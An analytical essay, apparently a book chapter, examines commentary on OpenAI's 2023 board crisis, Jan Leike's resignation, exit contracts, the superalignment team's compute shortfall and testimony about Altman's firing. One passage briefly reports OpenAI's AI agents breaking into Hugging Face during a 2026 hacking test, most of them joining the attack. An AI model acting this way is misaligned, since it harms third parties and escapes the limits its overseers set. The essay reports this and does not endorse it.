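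Companies make part of that choice when they pick training data. Soon after the crisis, a column in the British magazine *Prospect* cited an analysis by the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI of text from 15 million websites, which Google and Meta had used to train models. Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers were among the leading sources, so the text leaned towards rich countries, especially the United States and Britain. The columnist worried more about this slant than about killer machines, because ChatGPT's worldview could shape what people learn for a long time.

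De Kai said less about who should decide. One of his projects was an AI that checks facts and rephrases information to reduce readers' implicit biases. A company that ran such a tool on a large scale would have a lot of influence over how people understood the news, even if the company meant well.

### Whom the losing side spoke for

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations agency and writes a technology newsletter, came closest in this group to Roose's story of capitalists defeating the cautious. His Scientific American opinion piece, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, says that extremely rich people "defanged" a nonprofit because they disliked its personnel decisions. He considered OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity worthless once the board meant to enforce it had fallen. In his view, the nonprofit board now answered to Altman, who answered to the financial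 interests that had reinstated him.

Zitron mourned the departed directors as "technological idealists" without knowing what they had been trying to do. He admitted that nobody knew why they had fired Altman, but asserted in the same sentence that the reason was a conflict between the for-profit and nonprofit sides.

Malik, White and Doctorow agreed with him about who had won, as did Acemoglu and Johnson, who in a Los Angeles Times essay called the winners an "elite" that would impose its vision on everyone else. But Malik, White and Doctorow did not see the defeated directors as the public's representatives. They objected to a small group making decisions for everyone. That objection differs from the charge that believers in doom govern badly, because it would apply even to a competent board of doomers.

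The researcher Shazeda Ahmed had given grounds for this objection on 16 November, the day before the firing, in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023). She and colleagues at Princeton had traced the growth of the AI safety field and found a tight network of online forums, career advice, forecasting, research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. She argued that the press presented a few companies and individuals as speaking for more people than they represented. A group of Chinese and American organisations and individuals had proposed that companies spend up to 30 percent of their research budgets on AI safety, and she feared that such priorities would make solving known problems, such as discriminatory hiring tools, seem less urgent.

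Ahmed was right that the safety field had no public mandate, but the public may have shared its fear. Lovely (2024) reported in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, that in all but one survey from 2023 more Americans than not thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. Pollsters rarely asked people in the United States and Britain whether they wanted AI at or beyond the human level, but when they did, strong majorities said no. Telling a pollster that you are worried is easy, and these answers did not give the directors permission to act for anyone, but they do make it hard to dismiss the fear as a preoccupation of Silicon Valley.

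### A premise from 2023

Malik thought extinction was a fantasy partly because ChatGPT was so limited. In November 2023 he wrote that it could not grasp the meanings of words as people do and had "negligible understanding of the real world". He quoted Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, who did not expect AGI even "in the lifetime of your children's children". In March 2024 he judged Claude 3, a new model from Anthropic, the same way.

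People still dispute whether such systems understand anything, but the systems can do far more than they could then. By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May of that year. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

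In 2023 Malik called the idea that machines might exercise power over people "speculation unwarranted by current developments". The attack is a development he would now have to address, though it does not prove the doomers right, because breaking into a company's computers is far from ruling or exterminating humanity. Malik and Doctorow both relied on the description of AI as a very good next-word predictor, which no longer gives readers much idea of what these systems can do when people let them act.

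His argument about power has held up better because it never depended on AI being weak. A more capable system gives its owner more power over employees, customers and citizens. The argument still has supporters. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an article about a new book by Doctorow, criticises data centres, mass surveillance and war crimes. It accepts that the technology will survive in some form even if the investment bubble bursts, and calls for people, rather than AI bots and the "tech bros" behind them, to decide what happens next.

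### Why a writer need not choose

Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who had defended effective altruism over the firing, thought critics of corporate power were wrong to treat fear of extinction as a rival concern. For his *Jacobin* story he spoke or wrote to about three dozen people on different sides. Many of those who feared extinction told him that AI could be doing harm now and also end the world later. They compared themselves to climate campaigners, who can worry about long-term warming without neglecting the air pollution that harms people today.

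Lovely agreed with Doctorow that the quarrel over doom hid another divide, but he described that divide differently. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he wrote that a more meaningful divide separated people who want AI to earn more money from people who want to make it "more human". That puts many doomers and AI ethics researchers on the same side.

In late 2024 he applied this argument to OpenAI in an interview with the editor of the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*. The interview, Robinson's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, covers present harms, such as software that invented parts of hospital notes, as well as bioweapons and the loss of human control. Lovely called the superalignment team "a great example" of what commercial incentives do. Powerful systems make money, while safety research uses computers and engineers that could be building more of those systems,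 so the company broke its promise to the team and closed it within a year. The same reasoning applies to a hospital tool sold before it is reliable, because in both cases the company collects the revenue and other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

Lovely also responded to the claim that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products or put off regulation, which he thought had some truth in it. But Altman, who said before co-founding OpenAI that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", had talked much less about such dangers as he came closer to power and profit. Altman's latest essay on AI discussed only one risk, large-scale unemployment. If talk of doom had been mainly a sales technique, he would have had every reason to continue it.

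People from both camps have since acted together without having to agree about extinction. Fortune reported that in 2025 more than 30 experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from freeing its business from the control of its nonprofit, the one body that could overrule the company. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Margaret Mitchell, whom White had named among the thoughtful researchers she contrasted with the doomers.

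Unaccountable companies are only part of the explanation. Lovely thought competition between businesses had driven the recent recklessness, but he saw competition of any kind as the deeper cause and found it more frightening between countries. He wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers and, eventually, an agreement between the United States and China.

The two concerns can also lead to opposite policies, most obviously on secrecy. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether sharing AI widely would help a villain such as Dr Evil. Altman replied that the danger would be greater if only a few people controlled it, which is close to what Malik believes. Lovely worried that a future model might give a million people the skills to develop a bioweapon, and anyone who shares that worry will hesitate to publish such a model. Independent inspectors with a legal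 right to examine the model could partly address both concerns, provided the company did not choose them.

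## The view that the safety leaders' exits were an insider warning

Columnists who wrote about the board crisis had to guess what OpenAI's directors knew. In May 2024 they got a first-hand account when Jan Leike, who had run the company's research on controlling advanced AI, explained on X why he had resigned. That month, Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead, while several writers treated Leike's posts as testimony from an insider who had given up a senior job.

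### Leike's posts of 17 May 2024

Leike wrote on a Friday, the day after he stopped work. He began by thanking and praising his colleagues, and he listed his team's work, including InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that was trained on people's ratings of its answers. He said leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done. He had joined because he thought no company was a better place for this research, but he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities", until they reached "a breaking point".

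He complained that his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wanted the whole company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, and he listed security, monitoring, confidentiality, the effects of AI on society and the control of superhuman machines among the subjects it had neglected. In his best-known line, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" over "the past years", so he thought the trouble had begun before the board crisis.

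He did not name Altman, accuse anyone of lying, mention the company's pledge of computing power or describe a dangerous model. He called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor", which OpenAI had often said too. He also seems to have thought the company could still change. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that day, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, that he ended by telling the staff to "feel the AGI", a favourite phrase of Sutskever's, and to "ship" a change of culture. He told them he was counting on them.

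In his friendly farewell, Sutskever criticised nobody and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. Only Leike had issued a warning, though many accounts attributed it to both men.

### Lost trust and enforced silence

People on X asked "What did Ilya see?", supposing that Sutskever had come across an AI that could destroy humanity. Samuel, in *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, an article for Vox, thought the departures had less to do with pessimism about technology than with pessimism about Altman. Her anonymous sources said safety-minded employees had lost faith in him bit by bit, "like dominoes falling one by one". She counted at least five others who had quit or lost their jobs since November.

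One of their grievances was that Altman had been raising money from governments such as Saudi Arabia's for a new company that would make AI chips. Employees asked why, if he cared about safety, he was in such a hurry to collect chips, which would only speed up the technology. *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI* (2024), a blog post that quotes Samuel's article, disagrees that wanting chips is a bad sign. That objection has some merit, since a company that meant to be both first and careful would also need chips. But the complaint shows how far trust had fallen, and Samuel's sources had also stopped believing that OpenAI meant what it said about its values.

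Her sources may have been settling scores, since they belonged to or sympathised with the side that had lost. They also had a good reason to stay anonymous. On the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

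Piper had once seen Sutskever's and Leike's prominence as the best sign that OpenAI was committed to its mission. She recalled a 2019 interview in which she told Brockman that OpenAI was promising to build a general artificial intelligence, and Sutskever cut in to add that they would do it safely. She wrote that the departures "almost certainly" signaled a change in the company's interest in safety work. She also thought a company that truly wanted outside scrutiny would not require its former employees to stay silent.

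That last argument is strong. She was less persuasive when she suggested that the loss of senior safety staff cast doubt on OpenAI's stated reason for keeping its models secret. A company can neglect long-term safety research and still worry about what criminals would do with its models.

### Salib and the office-politics explanation

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, published by Lawfare, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib (2024) used the resignations to reinterpret the board crisis. He granted that in November 2023 it was "perhaps possible" to see the affair as "pure corporate politics", in which directors resented a charismatic founder's power, as could happen at any company. But he thought the new departures made this account "harder to believe".

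He argued that a researcher who fears AI has every reason to stay at OpenAI. The company had the best models to study, talented staff and a great deal of money, and an employee there could sound the alarm if something truly dangerous appeared. In his view, leaving would make sense only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work.

Salib then considered whether the team had become obsolete, because OpenAI had solved the problem or realised that it would never build anything so dangerous, and the team's leaders were trying to stay relevant. He countered that both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, since Leike had co-invented the training method that made chatbots useful and Sutskever had helped create GPT-2. He also considered whether people inside the company honestly disagreed about the risk, but argued that a company which had described an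 existential threat ten months earlier could not responsibly disband the team assigned to it, whatever it had learned since. He concluded that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously, or the people who had left and the ousted directors were all "delusional".

The order of events weakens his argument. The resignations came six months after the crisis, and Kahn reported, citing five people familiar with the superalignment team, that its difficulty getting computing power had worsened after November. Kahn's sources also said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win the argument over its share of computing power. Even if the firing had been office politics, Sutskever would have backed the losing side, his team would have lost its protector, and Leike would eventually have given up. The resignations would have looked much the same, so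 they are little evidence of why the directors acted.

One of Kahn's sources disagreed and said the shortage had affected the team from the start. That would support Salib's argument better, because it dates the neglect to before the firing, but it still doesn't link the neglect to the directors' decision. Salib made that link himself by writing that the board had doubted whether Altman would share "safety-relevant information". The board's statement had accused Altman of a lack of candour but hadn't mentioned safety.

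Salib also cited four people's departures as evidence: those of Sutskever, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on governance. But only Leike and Kokotajlo had publicly said they left because they had lost confidence in the company. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that O'Keefe reported being under no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI, so he could presumably have said so too.

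Other companies were also good places for safety work. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and in June Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Their exits therefore did not necessarily mean that OpenAI had abandoned safety altogether. The two men may have thought they could do better elsewhere, which is still a damaging judgement from people who knew the company so well.

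Salib's most useful point was that sceptical readers didn't have to fear AI themselves to accept the argument, because OpenAI said that it did. In 2023 Altman had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Leike and Sutskever had written the announcement of the superalignment team, so part of the belief Salib attributed to the company was theirs, and the company lost that part when they left.

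He also rejected the idea that OpenAI's warnings had been hype, arguing that cigarette and opioid makers hide the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect because a warning that AI could overpower humanity also promotes the technology by suggesting how capable it might become, while a warning that cigarettes kill gives no one a reason to buy them.

### How the Johansson dispute changed the story

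Three days after Leike's posts, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice. Altman had asked to use it for ChatGPT in September 2023, and she had declined. The company released a voice called Sky that many people thought sounded like her. In May 2024 Altman asked again, two days before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with an updated version of Sky. On the day of the demonstration he posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. OpenAI withdrew Sky after her lawyers wrote to the company.

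In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, Casey Newton connected the Johansson dispute to the resignations. He spent the first half of the column on Johansson, then wrote that her experience may not have been the most important thing to happen at OpenAI that week. He thought both stories were about a company that had changed since Altman's return and now wanted to win "at all costs". "And why bother with superalignment," he asked, "when there's winning to do?" He asked the same question about getting permission from actresses.

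Newton took the resignations seriously but did not use them as Salib did. He thought people had wrongly blamed AI safety for Altman's firing and that this mistake had led to "wide disparagement" of safety work, so he wasn't surprised that OpenAI then gave it a lower priority. His account, in which the crisis helped cause the neglect, fits most of what Kahn's sources said.

Charlie Warzel's column in *The Atlantic*, *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (2024), left out the resignations. Warzel treated the voice dispute as a small example of how the whole AI industry behaves. He argued that it takes people's work without consent because it considers its project too important to wait. He supported this with a video from autumn 2023 in which three OpenAI employees answered questions about the future. One of them, Jeff Wu, admitted it was "deeply unfair" that a small group could build AI and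 take everyone's jobs. Another, Kokotajlo, said that AGI would create enormous wealth, and that if people shared it even roughly fairly, everyone would become very rich. Warzel called this logic "cold, rationalist, and paternalistic".

Kokotajlo had resigned a month before the column appeared because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. Salib cited him as a witness against the company, and Warzel quoted him as an example of its arrogance. He may have been both, because someone can object to the way a company is building AGI without objecting to a few people building it. Malik's complaint about small elites would apply to Kokotajlo as much as to Altman.

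Readers could understand the voice dispute without having an opinion about superintelligence. Johansson had said no to OpenAI and then heard something like her own voice. But the dispute also turned Leike's warning into one more item in a case about Altman's character. Fortune (2024) put Johansson's accusation, the exit agreements and the missing computing power together in a "laundry list of PR problems". Leike worried that nobody knew how to control the systems OpenAI hoped to build, and the company would still face that problem even if Altman were perfectly honest.

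The accusation was also less certain than Newton suggested when he called Sky a "Johansson voice clone". Altman said OpenAI had cast another actress before he approached Johansson. On 22 May, *The Washington Post* reported that documents and the other actress's agent supported his account. His use of the word "her" still suggests that he enjoyed the resemblance. Even so, columnists who used the dispute to show what had gone wrong at OpenAI were relying on some of the weaker evidence available that week.

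### Whether OpenAI broke its promise on computing power

Columnists often conflated three claims: that OpenAI had broken a promise, that its safety culture was weak, and that its technology might be catastrophic. The evidence is strongest for the broken promise.

In July 2023 OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the superalignment effort. "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by that month, so it would not grow as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total quadrupled, the pledged amount would be 5 percent of it.

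One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate its share. OpenAI might have owed it 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the team would have received about 4 percent by the time it closed, ten months after it began.

Kahn's sources all agreed that the team got nothing close to 20 percent. It had an ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

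The *New Yorker* quantified the shortfall in 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine found that the team received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less work, so that percentage may overstate what the researchers could do. Kahn's account is consistent with the magazine's, but the two may share some sources, and neither fully records what OpenAI allocated.

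A figure of 1 or 2 percent is compatible with the pledge only if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. OpenAI could have said so until May 2024, when it disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. It could still argue that it had promised the computing power to a field of research rather than to one team, and that researchers elsewhere in the company were using it. OpenAI would need figures to support this, and it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

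Leike had written only that his team was "sometimes" short of computing power. The anonymous sources went further, but their claim is specific enough that OpenAI could have disproved it with a single number.

### Exit contracts and the shrinking safety staff

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's safety culture was weak, because outsiders could read the company's contracts but could not watch it test its models or see which warnings its managers ignored.

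Piper's second article, in Vox, explained how the exit agreements worked. OpenAI's employees often earned more in equity than in salary, and they could sell it only when the company organised a sale. People who left had 60 days to sign a release, which came with the lifelong ban on criticism, or lose equity they already owned. In two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave former employees only seven days to decide. When one man refused to sign and found a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future sales, which would have left him with shares that were valuable on paper but that he had no obvious way to sell.

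Piper also cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the clause on cancelling equity. Documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to take back equity or stop people selling it carried three signatures, all Altman's. He may have signed them without reading them, as chief executives sometimes do. Still, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019, though he said the team had noticed it only about a month before Piper's story.

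OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Within a week it promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses and to release former employees from them, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. The company said the old language "doesn't reflect our values". Piper called this a huge step forward but also wanted OpenAI to commit to not excluding critics from share sales.

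The contracts are good evidence that OpenAI tried to prevent criticism, but only indirect evidence about safety, since a company can bully its former employees and still test its products properly. They matter mainly because they make silence hard to interpret. After Piper's report, readers had less reason to be reassured by how few former employees had complained, since the contracts might have kept others quiet.

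Daniel Kokotajlo, the exception, left in April 2024 without signing. According to The Decoder, he said the equity he gave up would have equalled at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Kokotajlo's refusal and his decision to talk to Piper with bringing the agreements to light. Given OpenAI's later promises, he may not have lost the money, but he had no such promise when he refused and believed he was giving it up.

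Kokotajlo later supplied the best-known figure on the departures. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported his estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August. Those who had gone included Jeff Wu, from Warzel's video, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities only three months earlier. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated but were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published.

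Losing nearly half of a group that size within months is striking, but the loss is hard to interpret without a comparison. AI researchers change jobs often, and OpenAI also lost people who did not work on safety. Kokotajlo admitted that he could not speak for everyone who left. Some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams, so closing the superalignment team did not end all of that work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

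On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked them not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

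Four of the signers were current OpenAI employees who withheld their names, which fits the claim that people inside felt unable to speak. But four is a small number at a company that had 778 employees the previous November. The letter asked for a safe way to report failures but did not describe any failures, so it is weaker evidence against OpenAI's safety practices than its fame suggests.

Altman first responded to Leike by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, he and Brockman said OpenAI had adopted a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and would accept delayed releases if a model was not safe enough. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. This is a defensible way to do safety research, and it undermines the choice Salib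 presented between abandoning safety and delusion. But Leike had complained that OpenAI was neglecting its next models too, and Newton noted that Altman and Brockman had not addressed Leike's criticism directly.

### A colleague who did not leave in protest

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, had spent nearly two years on leave at OpenAI. Leike and Sutskever had recruited him, and he joined their superalignment team. In his blog post *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that Leike's resignation had come as a shock. He planned to finish his leave that summer as arranged and spend the remaining months on watermarking, which marks text so that others can tell an AI wrote it. As a temporary contractor he had no equity to lose, and as far as he knew he had signed no non-disparagement agreement.

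Aaronson wrote that he had "never once found a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. He found the people he met earnest about getting AI right, although he admitted that he had mostly mixed with colleagues who cared about safety. A reader objected that cynics would probably not have let him into such a room. Aaronson answered that he knew most of the people who had left, and that their opinions of the leadership's motives were closer to his than to the reader's.

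Another reader, under the name hnau, offered an explanation that doesn't assume bad faith. Technology companies often keep what engineers call a "science project", a team whose unstated purpose is to placate valued senior employees. If superalignment was partly that, OpenAI's leaders could have respected Sutskever, believed in the mission in a general way, and still put the team last whenever chips were scarce.

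Aaronson's account makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's talk of safety was a fraud from the beginning. It is a weaker response to Leike, who had also praised his colleagues but criticised their priorities. Aaronson thought it fair to ask "whether even good intentions can survive bad incentives".

He also wrote in a comment that people who take catastrophe seriously can reasonably hold OpenAI to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards" when judging that month's scandals, but that everyone else should judge it like any other company. He thought it did really well by that ordinary standard, and he put the Johansson affair within the normal range of corporate mistakes, far below leaded petrol or asbestos. This seems right about the Johansson voice but too generous to OpenAI about the exit contracts. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity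 was "egregious and unusual", and an employee can object to that without ever thinking about extinction.

Later evidence favours Leike on long-term research. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, and a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". By then more people had resigned, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed another group, set up in 2024 to promote its mission. None of this shows how well OpenAI tests the products it sells, and such testing was the kind of safety that Altman and Brockman had promised.

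### What a costly warning can prove

Leike and Kokotajlo also believed that AI could be catastrophic, and some readers took their sacrifices as a reason to believe it too. But those sacrifices are much better evidence that the two were sincere than that they were right.

Suppose ten in 100 researchers who fear AI would risk most of their wealth to stay free to criticise their employer, but only one in 100 who pretend to fear it would. If the two groups are the same size, a researcher who takes the risk is ten times more likely to be sincere than pretending. But the sincere researchers who take the risk would do so whether or not AI was dangerous, because people act on what they believe. Their sacrifice is evidence of danger only if researchers are more likely to fear AI when the danger is real.

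Leike and Kokotajlo were both worried about advanced AI before they joined OpenAI. Leike came to work on making it safe, and Kokotajlo came in 2022 hoping the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. Their opinion of the company changed while they worked there. Their testimony is therefore more valuable on OpenAI's priorities, which they saw for themselves, than on how systems that nobody has built will behave.

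Leike was worried about later models and whether the company would be ready for them, so he had no single secret to reveal. Some people made the opposite mistake and argued that departing employees could not really expect a catastrophe, or they would have broken their agreements and told everyone. That would follow only if the employees knew of a disaster about to happen.

Kokotajlo did make one claim that might draw on inside knowledge, that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI. Goldman countered with the opinion of Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all leading AI researchers, that AGI was still decades away and that people exaggerated its threat to humanity. LeCun had replied to Leike's posts that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. The cat comparison looks dated now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers, but in 2024 equally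 qualified people disagreed, and they learned no new facts about the technology from Leike's resignation.

Kokotajlo warned Goldman about groupthink at AI companies, where the majority's opinion and employees' own incentives shape what seems reasonable. Safety researchers who work closely together can fall into it too. OpenAI's superalignment announcement is better evidence than anyone's resignation because it gave a reason that outsiders could examine. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes the announcement as saying that existing methods of controlling AI "rely on humans' ability to supervise AI". People may not be able to supervise a system much smarter than themselves, and the company admitted that it had no solution. The announcement does not show how likely such a system is or whether it would do harm.

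Aaronson thought the board crisis had already shown that warnings based on judgement alone could achieve little. He told a reader that the industry would never slow down just because safety researchers were "getting bad vibes", and that it would take dramatic evidence from real life or a controlled experiment. He thought this made research on dangerous capabilities more important than before, relative to other safety research.

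## Whether safety was the reason the board fired Altman

Roose described capitalists beating the cautious, and the *Daily Beast* blamed doomers. Both readings hold only if the directors fired Altman because they worried about the dangers of AI, and neither writer knew the directors' motive. Three of the four directors who removed Altman have since testified under oath about their reasons, and Altman and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, have also given sworn accounts.

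The directors may have fired Altman over a particular danger, such as a model they thought he should not release. They may simply have stopped believing him, as could happen at any company. Or his lack of candour may have mattered more to them than it would have elsewhere, because they were supposed to oversee a dangerous technology and relied on him for information about it. Most of the early denials ruled out only a dispute over a particular danger, but many people took them to mean that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

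### The first week

The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not a director, so he was passing on what others had told him. OpenAI's executives also wanted Altman back, which gave them a reason to describe the trouble as a misunderstanding.

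Emmett Shear's denial on Sunday night deserves more weight. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was "completely different". The board had chosen Shear, and he was worried enough about AI to want to slow it down, so he had little reason to hide a safety motive. But he had only just been hired and was reportedly still asking for the directors' reasons in writing. He also denied only a "specific" disagreement, so the directors may still have had a general worry about whether the board could do its job.

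Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's report in *The Atlantic* that weekend suggested otherwise. They described a long conflict inside OpenAI between people who wanted to sell products quickly and others who wanted to move carefully. They reported, for instance, that the company released ChatGPT in 2022 more because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot than because it was sure ChatGPT would do good. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a blog note about their article, Willison (2023) wrote that it "strongly supports the theory" that this conflict had led to the firing.

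The article was good evidence that the two groups of employees were in conflict, but weaker evidence of why the board voted to fire Altman, because the directors Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo did not work at OpenAI. The conflict among the staff could have worried them without being their reason for firing him.

Casey Newton wrote in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, his Platformer column of 20 November, that the firing "didn't add up." The official statements "all but" exonerated Altman, he noted, which left no reason to dismiss someone who had built a company worth as much as $90 billion. Less than two months earlier, Newton had asked Toner on stage whether she would really use her power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she had avoided the question. After the firing, she declined to comment.

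Newton's own guess was that the board might have fired Altman over his other businesses. Altman was launching Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyeballs, and raising money for a venture fund and a company to make AI chips. Newton thought the chip company obviously conflicted with OpenAI's cautious mission, whatever Altman had told the board about it. This explanation involved both safety and candour, which most first-week columns did not connect. Newton still thought the directors had "botched" their role and could not have won a fight with Altman even if they had explained themselves well.

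### What Klein heard and what the lawyers found

By early December Ezra Klein had concluded that AI safety was clearly not behind the disagreements between Altman and the board. He said on a podcast with Newton and Roose, which *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) transcribes in part, that he had heard this "from both sides". At first he had not believed it, because he assumed that people in their position must have disagreed about something so fundamental.

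Klein's remark is among the best early evidence that the board did not fire Altman over a particular danger. If the directors had found one, their side would have had strong reason to tell a sympathetic columnist. But Klein ruled out only a disagreement about safety. A director could have agreed entirely with Altman about how dangerous AI is and still concluded that he was hiding things she needed to know to supervise him.

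On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review by WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers had hired. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed the former directors. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They also criticised the board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

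Toner and McCauley answered the same day. They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, and that accountability mattered most at companies building AGI, but they did not claim that the investigators had missed a dangerous product.

According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* found in April 2026 that the review had never produced a written report, so outsiders reading the summary cannot check how the lawyers separated distrust from concern about safety. Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, later testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was the firm's failure to tell the public what had happened, according to *The Verge*'s live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but her complaint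 is fair.

### Toner's podcast interview and two books

Toner first gave public examples on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, in late May 2024, the same week as the exchange of essays in *The Economist*. She said Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. According to her, the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor replied with the review's finding that product safety was not the cause of the firing.

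Taylor and Toner could both be right, though they seemed to contradict each other. A director can object to a chief executive's false description of a safety check without thinking that the product is unsafe. The ownership of the fund had nothing to do with safety.

*The Optimist* (2025), by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 about three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman said that all three had been approved by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. If Hagey is right, this is the clearest case in which the directors' distrust of Altman was also a concern about safety.

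In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that Sutskever told fellow directors he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. That is a judgement about Altman's fitness to control AGI, and it would make little sense at a company that wasn't trying to build it. It doesn't mean that Sutskever believed AGI already existed in November 2023.

### Sutskever's 52 pages

The most detailed account is the sworn testimony Sutskever gave outside court on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had been discussing Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo in a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

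The first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him what action he had thought appropriate.

Most of the examples in the deposition were about management. Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. He had neither accepted nor rejected the conditions of Dario Amodei, who, according to the memo, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. He had subtly retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback. Directors of a company with no dangerous products might well fire a chief executive for the same conduct.

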